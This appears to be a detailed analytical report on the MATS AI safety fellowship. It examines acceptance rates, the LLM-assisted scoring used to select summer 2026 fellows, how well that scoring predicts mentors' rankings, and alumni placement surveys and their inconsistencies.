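The May 2026 analysis has no figures on applicants' countries, and neither do MATS's pages for applicants. According to MATS's *Autumn 2026* page, MATS arranges J-1 visas, which are US visas for exchange visitors, for fellows from other countries. Fellows can choose London instead, but MATS doesn't offer visa support there. MATS sometimes lets strong candidates with other commitments take part in Berkeley part time, but not if they need a J-1 visa. These rules favour people who already have the right to be in the US or the UK, but they don't show how many applicants come from elsewhere.

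MATS lists previous fields but doesn't publish numbers for them. Its staff page gives backgrounds ranging from machine learning and mathematics to economics, biology and public health, and its advice page mentions engineers, undergraduates, PhD students and policy professionals. These lists show that people from these backgrounds are welcome, but not how many come from each.

The closest substitute for data on what applicants had studied is the track they chose in summer 2026, which describes the research they wanted to do. Of the 2,203 applicants, 1,683 (76%) chose the empirical track, 687 (31%) theory, 445 (20%) policy and strategy, 373 (17%) technical governance and 277 (13%) compute infrastructure. Applicants could choose several tracks and chose about 1.6 on average.

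The written summary of these figures is wrong in two places. Theory had over 200 more applicants than policy and strategy, which the summary lists as the second-largest track. In the table, the empirical track also had higher pass-through rates than compute infrastructure at every stage, and higher rates than theory at every stage except the mentors' ranking. The summary states that theory and compute infrastructure had higher rates than the empirical track at most stages.

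MATS has published no applicant figures for its autumn 2026 cohort, although applications closed on 7 June. Its August call for the next cohort, *MATS Winter 2027 applications are now open*, included several figures on alumni but none on applicants.

### The acceptance rate since 2022

The following series combines figures from Kidd, the two retrospectives and the May 2026 analysis. It omits cohorts 6.0, 7.0 and 9.0, which started between summer 2024 and winter 2025-26 and have no published rate.

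| Cohort | Applicants counted | People admitted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2022 | Not stated | Not stated | 33% |
| Summer 2023 | 461 | 60 fellows | 13.0% |
| Winter 2023-24 | 429 | 63 fellows | 14.7% |
| Summer 2025, completed applications | 1,454 | 98 fellows | 6.7% |
| Summer 2025, all who began | About 2,280 | 98 fellows | 4.3% |
| Summer 2026 | 2,203 | 126 offers | 5.7% |

The acceptance rate more than halved between summer 2022 and summer 2023. It then stayed at about 15%, the figure Kidd gave in reply to an outside assessment, before more than halving again by 2025. Between summer 2023 and summer 2026, the number of applicants grew almost fivefold while the number of places roughly doubled.

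The share of applicants who become fellows has probably changed little since 2025. The 5.7% for summer 2026 counts offers, and some people may have declined theirs. *MATS Autumn 2026 Fellowship*, the call for that cohort, gives 527 alumni, and the August call gives 631. Only the summer 2026 cohort should have finished between the two calls, so it probably had about 104 fellows. That would be 4.7% of applicants, close to the 4.3% for summer 2025. Both percentages count everyone who filled in the first form as an applicant.

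The gender table partly covers the missing cohorts. Among people with a recorded gender, 9.1% passed in MATS 7.0, 6.6% in 8.0, 9.7% in 9.0 and 7.8% in 10.0. These rates fell when the pool grew and rose when it shrank, with no steady decline after 2024, though passing isn't the same as admission.

### What the fall means for who gets in

Kidd cited the falling rate in his argument with a critic who worried that MATS was recruiting people who did not care deeply about the risks of AI. The critic thought the fall fitted this worry, since applicants feel more pressure to look like whatever MATS selects for when more people are trying to get in. Another participant argued more narrowly that you can't infer anything about quality from a falling rate without further assumptions. Kidd agreed that he had not meant the rate as a rebuttal by itself.

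In the same exchange, Kidd said that mentors' ratings of fellows had consistently risen. His critic suspected that this was because more mentors now wanted little besides machine-learning skill. Kidd agreed that this was basically correct, writing that more and more mentors cared mainly about whether fellows could carry out research, not what they knew about AI safety strategy. He saw this as a strength, and added that most of the technical mentors his critic rated highly seemed to think strategy could be learned on the job. He also thought that the share of fellows good at connecting theory with experiments had probably fallen, though the number of such fellows had generally grown with the program.

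The two largely agreed on what had changed but disagreed on whether it was good. Their disagreement is about which mentors MATS picks, because mentors choose the fellows. MATS accepted every mentor who applied in summer 2022 but only 27% for winter 2025-26, so the people who select mentors now largely decide what kind of fellow gets in. Mentor selection also affects who applies, and the applicant figures don't include people it puts off. One person in the discussion, who had no technical background and wanted to think about the nature of intelligence, had struggled to find a suitable mentor and was unsure about applying.

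In the May 2026 analysis, mentors' average ratings of fellows stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 from MATS 6.0 to 9.0, and the share of fellows they rated highly stayed at roughly 25% to 35%. These figures don't support a decline. They don't support a consistent rise either, at least since 2024, though Kidd may have had earlier cohorts in mind. The ratings can't settle the argument, because they measure how well fellows gave mentors what they wanted, and the critic's complaint was about what mentors wanted.

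A better test would follow applicants' motives over time. For summer 2026, MATS scored applicants' explanations of how their work would reduce the risks from AI, and those with higher scores were somewhat more likely to be ranked by a mentor. Scores from only one cohort can't show whether applicants' motives have changed. MATS could check the critic's claim about the pool by scoring later cohorts or old applications in the same way.

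## How MATS chose its summer 2026 fellows

For summer 2026, MATS scored applicants centrally and passed only some of them on to mentors. Before 2026, it let its mentors make most of the choices. In the winter 2024-25 and summer 2025 cohorts, each stream (a mentor or mentor team with its own projects) reviewed its own applicants. In winter 2025-26, central reviewers also scored applications, according to MATS's *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?*.

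### The three stages

Applications closed on 18 January 2026, and MATS planned to announce decisions by early April. In stage 1, applicants described their background, experience and motivation, and chose one or more of five research tracks. MATS used a language model to reject those who clearly fell short of a minimum standard. In stage 2, it used a language model to grade the rest against written criteria, then combined the grades into a composite score. In stage 3, the applicants who advanced applied to particular streams. Mentors read these applications, often set work tests or held interviews, and ranked the people they wanted. MATS made offers to people near the top of these rankings and waitlisted the others.

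MATS counted the following numbers at each step:

| Step | People | Share of all applicants | Share of the step before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% | |
| Passed the first screen | 1,991 | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Reached stage 3 | 804 | 36.5% | 40.4% |
| Got a test, an interview or other follow-up from a stream | 519 | 23.6% | 64.6% |
| Ranked by at least one stream | 189 | 8.6% | 36.4% |
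| Received an offer | 126 | 5.7% | 66.7% |

Stage 2 scoring removed 1,187 people, more than all the other steps combined. MATS's *Stream–applicant matching* reports that 126 people received offers and 108 accepted. Those 108 were 4.9% of applicants, and 40 of them joined the stream they had listed as their first choice. MATS's *Summer 2026* gives the cohort size as 120, which may be the planned size or may include people admitted later from the waitlist. MATS said in its call for applications that roughly half of its fellows are international, but without the same figure for applicants we can't tell whether people from abroad had a better or worse chance.

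The language model also recommended to mentors whether to advance or reject each applicant in each stream the person had applied to. MATS's *How well did the LLM's stream recommendations match actual rankings?* reports that the model had recommended advancing 97.7% of the people whom streams later ranked. The model recommended advancing in 91% of all cases, so random recommendations at the same rate would have included about 91% of the people ranked. The strength of the recommendation was more informative. Streams ranked 5.9% of the applicants with a strong recommendation, 2.1% of those with a weak one and 0.7% of those whom the model recommended rejecting.

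### The funnel by track

| Track | Applied | Passed the first screen | Reached stage 3 | Ranked | Offers | Ranked, as a share of stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical | 1,683 | 1,592 | 638 | 147 | 107 | 23% |
| Theory | 687 | 600 | 229 | 75 | 36 | 33% |
| Policy and strategy | 445 | 402 | 201 | 30 | 17 | 15% |
| Technical governance | 373 | 341 | 157 | 25 | 20 | 16% |
| Compute infrastructure | 277 | 214 | 69 | 14 | 6 | 20% |

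People who chose several tracks are counted in the row for each one, so the offers add up to 186 although only 126 people received one. The 107 offers in the empirical row went to people who had chosen that track, some of whom may have joined a theory or governance stream.

Subtracting the empirical row from the totals shows that 520 people did not choose the empirical track. Mentors ranked 42 of them (8.1%), almost the same share as among those who chose it (8.7%). But only 19 of the 42 received an offer, compared with 107 of the 147 ranked people who chose the empirical track. The other streams may have had fewer places for the people mentors ranked.

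MATS gives more than one figure for the number of people in stage 3. The figure of 804 counts people whose records show that they got at least that far. Two of its other analyses count 1,059 people who applied to at least one stream, and MATS's *10.0 process & design questions* gives 1,064. For the empirical track, the first method gives 638 people and the second gives 791. MATS doesn't explain the difference, which affects the success rate. Mentors ranked 24% of the people in stage 3 if there were 804, and 18% if there were 1,059.

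### Scoring an applicant

MATS's *Are the composite weights right?* gives the formula for the empirical track:

Composite = 0.50 × (relevance × research skills) + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

Technical execution = 0.50 × machine-learning engineering + 0.30 × software engineering + 0.20 × mathematics

The relevance multiplier is 1.0 if the applicant's research experience directly matches the streams they want, 0.85 if it comes from an adjacent area, and 0.60 if it comes from a distant one. The composite runs from 0 to 4, so the individual grades presumably do too.

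Take an invented applicant, a computational biologist who wants to move into AI safety. She has a 3 for research skills, software engineering, mathematics and soft skills, and a 2 for machine-learning engineering. Her technical execution is 0.50 × 2 + 0.30 × 3 + 0.20 × 3 = 2.5. Her composite then depends on how relevant MATS considers her research:

| Relevance | Research part | Technical part | Soft skills part | Composite |
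|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct (1.0) | 1.50 | 0.875 | 0.45 | 2.83 |
| Adjacent (0.85) | 1.275 | 0.875 | 0.45 | 2.60 |
| Distant (0.60) | 0.90 | 0.875 | 0.45 | 2.23 |

MATS did not publish a cutoff, but its *Did the special-advance pathways add value?* gives an average composite of 2.46 for empirical applicants in stage 3 and 1.78 for most of those who didn't reach it. The biologist would be comfortably above the stage 3 average with direct relevance, but with distant relevance she would fall between the two averages and might not reach a mentor.

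The policy and governance tracks used a different formula. MATS's *Does the policy/governance rubric work?* describes a grade for analytical communication in place of technical execution, and two relevance multipliers, one for policy and one for technical work. An applicant could therefore be rated distant on one multiplier and direct on the other.

### What the multiplier does to people changing field

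The discount is largest for applicants with the highest research grades. A distant applicant's research grade counts at only 60%, which lowers the composite by 0.2 points for every point of research skill. A top grade of 4 therefore counts as 2.4, less than a directly relevant researcher's 3. Technical skill can't always make up the loss. If the biologist had perfect grades in all three technical subjects, her distant composite would be 2.75, still below the 2.83 she would have had with direct relevance and her actual technical grades.

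A reasonable argument for a discount is that someone who spends the first four weeks of a 12-week fellowship learning the basics of the field has less time for research. But some research skills, such as choosing a good question or noticing that a result is wrong, carry over between fields, and 0.60 is a steep discount if mentors need those skills most.

The discount also fits poorly with how MATS recruits. MATS welcomed people whom "traditional pipelines may overlook" in its call for summer 2026, and technical researchers without machine-learning experience in its call for winter 2027. Such people can still get in, but they need higher grades than a reader of the calls might expect. Most tracks didn't require people to name streams in stage 1, and about 10% of the stage 3 applicants from those tracks had named none. It isn't clear what MATS compared these applicants' experience with when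 it assigned their multipliers.

### How well the score predicted mentors' choices

MATS measured the composite by its AUC (area under the curve). This is the probability that a randomly chosen applicant whom a mentor ranked has a higher score than a randomly chosen applicant whom no mentor ranked. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and an AUC of 1 means that every ranked applicant outscored every unranked one.

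MATS's *Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* reports an AUC of 0.823 for the score among all 1,683 empirical applicants. This overstates how well the score predicted mentors' judgment, because MATS also used it to decide which applicants the mentors would see. Suppose 100 people apply, the 50 with the highest scores go to the mentors, and the mentors pick 10 of them at random. Each of the 10 has a higher score than all 50 whom the mentors didn't see and, on average, than half of the other 40. The AUC is (50 + 20) / 90 = 0.78, even though the mentors ignored the score. With MATS's numbers and a strict cutoff, the same calculation gives 0.79.

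Among the 791 empirical applicants in stage 3, the composite predicted mentors' choices with an AUC of 0.678 (95% interval 0.631 to 0.724). This figure avoids the circularity but is affected by range restriction. MATS had already rejected most people with low scores, and the remaining applicants' scores were too similar to distinguish them as well. The composite would probably have predicted mentors' choices better if mentors had also reviewed the people MATS rejected, but they didn't, so this can't be checked.

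In MATS's table, 16%, 30% and 31% of applicants in the three lowest-scoring fifths reached Stage 3, although MATS wrote that these groups "essentially never reach Stage 3". Some probably qualified through another track. MATS also let 14 people into Stage 3 for top programming scores and 133 because of the language model's stream recommendations. Mentors ranked 22 people from the three lowest fifths, or 15% of all the empirical applicants they ranked.

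For the next round, MATS recommended rejecting everyone below about the 30th or 40th percentile of the stage 3 scores, saying that mentors almost never ranked them. The table in MATS's *How does composite percentile predict outcomes in detail?* contradicts this. Mentors ranked 19% of the lowest tenth, 7% of the next, 30% of the third and 2% of the fourth. A cutoff at either percentile would have excluded about a quarter of the 130 people in the table whom mentors ranked. A few may have been theory applicants with low empirical scores, but the pattern is too uneven to be a good basis for automatic rejection.

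MATS had chosen the formula's weights by judgment, so it also calculated which weights would best match the mentors' rankings. These were 0.57 for research skills, 0.23 for mathematics, 0.15 for software engineering and zero for machine-learning engineering. They raised the AUC only from 0.674 to 0.710 in a sample with 65 ranked applicants, and MATS does not mention testing them on anyone outside that sample. Giving all five grades equal weight did as well as the official formula, with an AUC of 0.675. The exact weights therefore matter little, partly because mentors want different things. MATS found that streams on interpretability favoured mathematics and research skills, while streams on controlling AI systems favoured software engineering and soft skills.

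MATS tested the relevance multipliers in the same way and called them "essentially optimal" because no alternative improved the AUC by more than 0.01. But it tried only values from 0.4 to 0.7 for distant experience, so it never tested the formula without a discount. It also used mentors' rankings as the standard, so if mentors preferred familiar backgrounds, a discount on unfamiliar ones would look correct even if people from distant fields would have done equally good research.

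### Applicants who already know the field

People who had applied to MATS before did much better than newcomers. According to MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*, mentors ranked 15.2% of the 567 returning applicants and 6.2% of the 1,633 others. Among empirical applicants in stage 3, they ranked 25.9% of returning applicants and 14.6% of newcomers.

The mentors' choices contributed at least as much to returning applicants' advantage over newcomers as the earlier stages did, although MATS concluded that most of it came from clearing those stages. The ratio between the two groups shrank from 2.4 to 1.8, but the gap grew from 9.0 to 11.3 percentage points. About 49% of all returning applicants reached stage 3 as empirical applicants, against 31% of newcomers (a ratio of 1.6). The composite doesn't explain the mentors' choices, because the two groups in stage 3 had almost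 the same average (2.51 and 2.44).

The difference was similar between applicants with and without a referee at an AI safety organisation. Each applicant could name up to two referees, and 250 people named someone at such an organisation. Mentors ranked 19.6% of these applicants and 7.2% of the rest, according to MATS's *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?*. The second group includes 412 people with no referee on record, many of whom MATS rejected before they had finished applying. Without them, the second figure is 8.9%. References from machine-learning academics were associated with a smaller advantage (11.3% against 7.1%), and references from other industries with a disadvantage (4.4% against 9.2%).

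MATS also asked applicants to put a list of AI risks in order, and scored from 0 to 100 how closely their order matched a reference ordering. MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* divides applicants into fifths by this score:

| Fifth | Average score | Ranked by a mentor |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 40.5 | 3.8% |
| Second | 57.9 | 5.3% |
| Third | 69.7 | 8.4% |
| Fourth | 81.2 | 10.5% |
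| Highest | 94.8 | 15.1% |

The AUC was 0.646 among all applicants and 0.612 among empirical applicants in stage 3. MATS did not publish the reference ordering, but someone who has taken an AI safety course or read the field's forums would have a good idea of it. An applicant who disagreed with it for good reasons would get a low score.

All of these favour people with existing ties to the field. Having a referee at an AI safety organisation usually means having worked with someone there. Returning applicants have known about MATS for at least one application round and know what the form asks for. But able people are also more likely to have each of these. Someone who has worked at a safety organisation has probably learned something useful there, and the strongest of last year's rejected applicants are probably the most likely to reapply. If a mentor ranks such a person, the ranking alone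 doesn't show whether the mentor was responding to skill or familiarity.

The number of kinds of AI safety activity applicants had done barely predicted their ranking (an AUC of 0.525). This is some evidence that ties to the field were not enough to rank highly, though the measure is crude because an online course counts as much as a year at a research organisation.

Nanda had already taught 23 of the applicants in his own training phase. Central review rejected 14 of them, but mentors still ranked eight of those 14. Working with these eight may have given Nanda strong evidence that they were good, or he may have favoured people he knew.

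Later performance would help to separate the two explanations. If mentors favoured connected applicants beyond what their ability justified, those applicants should do worse as fellows than others whom mentors ranked equally highly. MATS had no ratings of the summer 2026 fellows when it did the analysis, but its *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* examines the previous cohort. The 32 fellows with a referee at an AI safety organisation had an average rating of 7.65 out of 10, and the other 54 averaged 7.31, a difference that chance could easily explain. Having such a referee did not help predict ratings beyond what central reviewers' scores already predicted. This gives no sign that such references led mentors to choose worse fellows, but a moderate effect could easily go unnoticed in a group this small.

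MATS could easily learn more. It could hide the referees' names and employers from half of the mentors and see how much the rankings changed. Returning applicants reported on the form only that they had applied before, but MATS could check their earlier applications to see whether they had come close to admission. MATS now tells applicants that an earlier application "doesn't count against you", and there is no evidence in the figures that it does.

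### Programming tests and mentors' ratings

MATS continued to use the programming test it had bought from CodeSignal in winter 2023-24. It later compared scores with fellows' performance in cohorts 7.0 to 9.0, which all took the same version. The test predicted who met the mentors' standard for admission, with AUCs of 0.709, 0.703 and 0.783. It did not predict how mentors later rated the fellows on domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the mission. The correlations with the average rating were −0.11 (57 fellows), −0.18 (70) and +0.02 (71), or about −0.09 combined, with a 95% interval from roughly −0.23 to +0.05.

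MATS called this a paradox and recommended dropping the test or giving it less weight. The result is less paradoxical than it looks, because only admitted fellows have ratings. Most people with low test scores never became fellows, and this range restriction weakens the correlation. Selection on other qualities can weaken it further. Someone admitted with a poor test score must have impressed the mentors in another way, such as with an excellent research record, while someone with a perfect score could get in with a weaker record. Among fellows, these other strengths partly offset low test scores, so the test can predict ratings less well than it would among all applicants.

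Fellows with higher programming scores tended to have lower ratings for commitment to the mission in all three cohorts (−0.29, −0.33 and −0.14). The same effect could produce this pattern if mentors admitted weaker programmers only when they were unusually committed. The pattern could also be read as support for Kidd's critic, who doubted applicants' motives.

The evidence therefore shows that the test doesn't help distinguish between people who are already good enough to be fellows. MATS never admitted enough people who failed the test to find out whether they would have done just as well. Kidd had cited rising programming scores as evidence that fellows were improving, and this finding weakens that argument.

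For summer 2026, MATS used a different test. MATS's *Do additional Stage-2 signals add value over the composite?* reports that the test predicted mentors' rankings in stage 3 with an AUC of 0.606, and that adding it to the composite made almost no difference. One group of mentors, led by Anthropic and OpenAI researchers, also set its own five-hour engineering task, which 87 people completed. MATS's *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* reports a correlation of 0.05 between their results and the composite, with a wide interval (−0.17 to +0.26). All 87 had already passed several rounds of selection, so range restriction applies here too.

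Taken together, the application data explain little of the variation in fellows' ratings. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* reports R², the share of that variation a statistical model accounts for, as 0.08 for cohort 7.0, 0.34 for 8.0 and 0.26 for 9.0. MATS summarised these values as less than 25%, but only the value for cohort 7.0 is below that.

The real figures are probably lower still. A model with many inputs and few people fits some of the random variation, so R² rises even if the inputs are useless. The usual correction is

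adjusted R² = 1 − (1 − R²)(n − 1) / (n − k − 1)

where n is the number of people and k the number of inputs. If MATS entered every feature it lists separately, there were five inputs for 7.0 and nine for each later cohort. The adjusted values are then about zero for 7.0, 0.23 for 8.0 and 0.12 for 9.0.

Some of this is due to limits of the ratings. Half of the 9.0 fellows had average ratings between 6.75 and 8.25, which leaves little variation to explain. MATS also found that a single overall impression accounted for 60% to 70% of the variation across the four qualities, so mentors may not have judged them separately. A fellow's rating also depends on the project and the mentor, which can't be known from an application. MATS concluded that applications can at best identify people unlikely to succeed, and that choosing among the strongest fifth is largely guesswork.

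MATS has nevertheless kept testing applicants. It described its new standardised assessments for autumn 2026 as measuring "the skills most predictive of success", a strong claim given these results. Empirical applicants for winter 2027 take one or two assessments of research taste and technical implementation, with three to five hours for the coding part. The research-taste test has some support from summer 2026. MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* reports that mentors ranked 47% of the people with the highest grade and 12% of those with the lowest. The test's results were almost unrelated to the composite, so it probably measured something the composite did not. It is unknown whether the test predicts how fellows perform, because MATS has published no comparison of either test with mentors' ratings.

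## Where MATS alumni went

Mentors stop rating fellows when the fellowship ends, so later evidence of what MATS achieves has to come from its alumni. MATS has published results from three follow-up surveys, and its homepage gives one placement figure, currently 75%. The surveys had small samples, and MATS does not state how it calculated the homepage figure.

### The survey published in October 2024

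The oldest of the three surveys covers the first four cohorts, up to summer 2023. Seventy-two alumni replied, or 46%, which means there were about 157 in all. Of the respondents, 78% worked on alignment, counting the 49% who had a job or internship in alignment or AI control (ways of keeping an untrustworthy system from doing damage) and the 29% who did alignment research independently. One respondent (1.4%) worked on AI capabilities (making AI systems more powerful).

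Nobody knows from this survey what the other 85 alumni were doing, but the limits are easy to calculate. If r is the response rate and p the share of respondents who work on alignment, then

lowest possible share = r × p = 0.46 × 0.78 = 36%

highest possible share = r × p + (1 − r) = 0.36 + 0.54 = 90%

These limits assume that either none or all of the non-respondents work on alignment, and neither is likely. If non-respondents were half as likely as respondents to work on alignment, about 57% of all alumni would work on it.

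The 78% includes the 29% doing independent research. Some independent researchers have a grant and a clear project, while others are between jobs and would take a job if they got one, and the survey doesn't separate the two. If independent research doesn't count, the share of all alumni with an alignment job or internship could be anywhere from 22% to 76%.

MATS also asked alumni how much it had contributed to their publications, and 78% of respondents said that their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the program. "Possibly" is a low bar, since few authors could rule out that a mentor and ten weeks of funding had made a difference. The question about timing is more informative, and only 24% said that MATS had brought a publication forward by a month or more (14% by one to six months and 10% by more than six).

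### Five months after an extension

The 36 scholars in the spring 2024 extension had already done well at MATS, because mentors had to endorse them before they could stay on. MATS surveyed and interviewed 18 of them about five months after the extension ended. Eleven (61%) were working full time on AI safety, four (22%) were doing some safety-related work, and three (17%) had no job. Six of the 18 were independent researchers and four were in PhD programs. Among all 36, the share working full time on safety could be from 31% to 81%.

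Most of these scholars had hoped to join a frontier lab, one of the few companies that build the most advanced AI models. MATS found no clear case in which someone who had planned to do this succeeded. One person joined a frontier lab, but in a technical job outside safety. Others found that employers wanted three to five years of engineering experience, or had visa problems. MATS called the three cases of unemployment a partial failure of its process for helping people leave the program, and said it would offer more career coaching.

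This report is the frankest of the three and has the least flattering figures. They describe people soon after their funding ended, so some had probably found work a year later. But they also show that independent research and further study can make up much of a high placement rate.

### The survey of 2025

A survey from the third quarter of 2025 received 123 replies from people in all cohorts up to summer 2025. MATS then had about 450 alumni, so if the survey went to all of them, about 27% replied. If 80% of respondents worked in AI safety, the share among all alumni could be anywhere from 22% to 95%.

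In its May 2026 analysis, MATS broke down the answers of 106 respondents by cohort, leaving out the earliest cohorts because it had no application data for them. A cohort number ending in .1 marks the extension that follows a program. Each person is counted once, under the latest phase they took part in, so someone who did both the summer 2024 program and its extension is in row 6.1. The table below converts the percentages MATS published into numbers of people, with totals in the bottom row.

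| Latest cohort | People | Any publication | Paper at a top conference | Received funding | At an AI safety organisation | At a frontier lab |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | 10 | 7 | 3 | 9 | 9 | 8 |
| 5.0 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| 5.1 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 6.0 | 11 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 11 | 10 |
| 6.1 | 12 | 10 | 6 | 10 | 12 | 8 |
| 7.0 | 10 | 7 | 3 | 3 | 10 | 8 |
| 7.1 | 20 | 15 | 6 | 6 | 18 | 14 |
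| 8.0 | 15 | 6 | 2 | 3 | 15 | 13 |
| 8.1 | 18 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 17 | 18 |
| All | 106 | 68 (64%) | 35 (33%) | 49 (46%) | 101 (95%) | 86 (81%) |

The groups are so small that most differences between rows mean little. In row 5.1, each person accounts for 25 percentage points, and four out of four is compatible with a true rate as low as 51%. In row 5.0, the interval for three out of six people at a frontier lab runs from 19% to 81%.

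The fall in publications is unlikely to be due to chance. All ten people in rows 5.0 and 5.1 had published, compared with 12 of the 33 in rows 8.0 and 8.1. But the summer 2025 program was still running, or had only just ended, when MATS sent the survey. Papers take months to finish, so the newest fellows would have published less even if they were stronger than earlier fellows.

MATS also counted blank answers as "no", which can only lower the percentages. If half of the 18 people in row 8.1 skipped the question on publications, for example, the six who reported one would be 67% of those who answered, not 33%. MATS did not publish the number of blanks, so the size of the effect is unknown. Its advice to read the survey as an upper bound is therefore unreliable for publications and funding.

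Grant funding is a poor measure of alumni success, because alumni who take company jobs do not need grants. A low funding figure could mean that people found jobs quickly.

### Where the text and the table disagree

MATS wrote that 50% to 80% or more of respondents, depending on the cohort, reported working at an AI safety non-profit or for-profit. But in the table, the lowest cohort share is 83% (five of six people) and the overall share is 95%. The range in the text fits the frontier lab column better, where the lowest share is 50%, so whoever wrote the summary may have read the wrong column or used an earlier version of the table.

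The summary of what alumni valued is also doubtful. MATS concluded that "professional connections" and a stronger résumé dominated, and that alumni named skills less often. In fact, skills came first:

| Benefit | Respondents who named it |
|---|---|
| Increased research or technical skill | 32 |
| Stronger résumé | 30 |
| Professional connections | 24 |
| Reference from mentor | 21 |
| One-to-one support from MATS staff | 13 |
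| Other | 6 |

The résumé, the connections and the reference make up 75 of the 126 mentions, which could support the conclusion if all three count as help with getting known. But respondents could name more than one benefit, so those 75 mentions may come from as few as 30 people.

How much good the program does depends partly on whether it teaches research skills or mainly vouches for people. Teaching adds to the number of capable researchers, while vouching changes who gets a job that an employer might have filled anyway, though it may also save the employer time in finding someone. The alumni survey suggests that MATS does some of each, but alumni can't easily tell which got them hired.

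### Can nearly everyone work at both?

Taken literally, the table places 101 of the 106 respondents at an AI safety organisation and 86 at a frontier lab, so at least 81 must have been at both. Some overlap makes sense, because someone on the safety team at Anthropic or Google DeepMind could fairly count as both. But that would still put four-fifths of respondents at a handful of companies, which is hard to reconcile with MATS's 2024 follow-up of 18 extension scholars, only one of whom had joined a frontier lab.

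Row 8.1 is the clearest sign of an error. It lists all 18 people as being at a frontier lab, but they had only just started a funded extension of their MATS research when the survey took place. The safety organisation column could make sense if they named MATS as their employer, but the lab column could be right only if every one of them had already left for a lab job or was combining one with the extension.

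The column therefore probably records something other than a current job. Respondents may have ticked the kind of organisation where their mentor worked or where they hoped to work, or the software that sorted the answers may have matched too many of them. Only the original answers could show which happened. Until MATS corrects the column, nobody should quote it as the share of alumni at frontier labs.

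### The placement figure MATS advertises

MATS has repeated a figure close to 80% for two years while the group it describes has changed:

| When | Alumni covered | Share working in the field |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | 72 respondents from the first four cohorts | 78% |
| Autumn 2025 | Alumni who graduated before 2025 | 80% |
| Call for summer 2026 | All alumni, when MATS had supported 446 people | About 80% |
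| Homepage, mid-2026 | All alumni, when there were over 527 | 80% |
| Homepage, after August 2026 | All alumni, when there were 631 | 75% |

The last two rows come from two versions of the MATS homepage, the archived *Launch your career in AI alignment & security* and its successor, *Advance your career in AI alignment & security*. The sentence about alumni "now working in AI alignment, transparency, and security" is the same in both except for the percentage. Neither page explains how MATS counted, how many alumni it could trace, or whether the percentage includes independent researchers and people still in the extension.

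If both figures are accurate to the nearest percent, the number of alumni in the field grew from about 422 to about 473, only about half as much as the total, which grew by 104. The new alumni finished in August 2026, so many had presumably not found a job yet, which would explain the fall from 80% to 75% without anyone having left the field. But MATS accepts over 80% of fellows for the extension, so this explanation works only if MATS doesn't count people in the extension among the 75%. The 80% may also have been out of date, in which case the fall happened earlier.

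MATS has been more specific about employers. In autumn 2025, it counted more than 200 alumni at a list of organisations that included the AI companies Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, the UK AI Security Institute, the research institute RAND, and safety non-profits such as Redwood Research and METR. The total doesn't show how many were at the three companies. MATS also said that 10% of alumni who had graduated before 2025 had co-founded active AI safety or security start-ups. The best-known example is Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. Its chief executive has said it "almost certainly would not have happened without MATS".

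### Safety jobs and capabilities jobs

Critics of programs like MATS worry more about alumni who go on to make AI more powerful than about those who leave the field. MATS replied in an online discussion that, according to its long-term career data, alumni in safety jobs outnumber those in capabilities jobs 8 to 1. It doesn't appear to have published the data or explained how it classified the jobs.

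The 8-to-1 ratio of alumni in safety to alumni in capabilities differs from the 2024 survey, in which 56 of 72 respondents worked on alignment and one on capabilities. If 80% of alumni are in safety, the ratio implies that 10% are in capabilities, about seven times the survey's 1.4%. Chance doesn't easily explain the gap, because the confidence interval for the survey figure runs from 0.2% to 7.5%. People who went into capabilities may have been less likely to answer a survey from a safety program, or may have described their work as safety when MATS would not. Some may also have changed jobs since the survey.

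Two other figures fall between these. Earlier in 2024, Kidd wrote that 3.7% of surveyed alumni said they worked on capabilities. That would fit two people out of 54 and may be an early count from the same survey. He mentioned one alumnus who had joined a capabilities team and moved to safety projects as soon as possible, so one person could account for the gap between 3.7% and 1.4%. An outside researcher reviewed the profiles of 647 alumni of nine fellowships, including 218 from MATS, and estimated that about 30 (4.5%) worked at frontier labs outside teams explicitly devoted to safety. The estimate was quick, relied partly on AI tools, and doesn't separate MATS from the other eight programs.

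All of these show that far more alumni work on safety than on capabilities. Whether 8 to 1 is good enough depends on how much a safety researcher is worth relative to a capabilities researcher. A defender of MATS illustrated this with invented numbers. If there are 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, and a program adds 500 people to each group, the ratio of capabilities to safety researchers falls from 10 to 1 to 7 to 1, because the safety group grows by 50% and the capabilities group by only 5%. On this view, even an equal split would help. MATS has gone much further, suggesting that one new safety researcher could make up for 10 or even 100 new capabilities researchers.

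The illustration assumes that the ratio between the two groups is what matters. If the main problem is how little time remains before AI becomes dangerous, 500 more capabilities researchers do harm that a better ratio doesn't undo. The illustration also assumes that the two kinds of work are separate. One participant in the discussion objected that making today's models more reliable also makes them more useful, and so speeds up capabilities, but may do little to help control much more powerful systems. If that is right, some of the people counted as safety researchers should be counted as capabilities researchers.

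### The argument over frontier labs

Much of the disagreement concerns alumni who do safety work inside the companies that build frontier models. When MATS asked its scholars in 2024 which organisations they wanted at a career fair, the three most popular were Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. A critic who worked on AI policy asked whether the best thing a training program could do was to serve as "an upskilling program for the scaling labs". The critic argued that these companies were already much better able than governments to hire and pay top technical people. The critic also thought that MATS had partly shaped its scholars' preferences by selecting both the mentors and the scholars. ERA, another fellowship, planned to have two-thirds of its fellows work on governance.

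Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability work at Google DeepMind and acknowledged his bias, replied that whoever builds the most powerful AI needs an excellent alignment team. He argued that some research is only possible with direct access to frontier models, and that a lab is a better place than most to learn engineering. He added that 44% of that winter's scholars had worked on interpretability, and that the labs had some of the strongest teams in that field. MATS replied that it wanted more governance mentors but couldn't find them. It had approached 25 governance and policy researchers before its next two programs, and seven had expressed interest.

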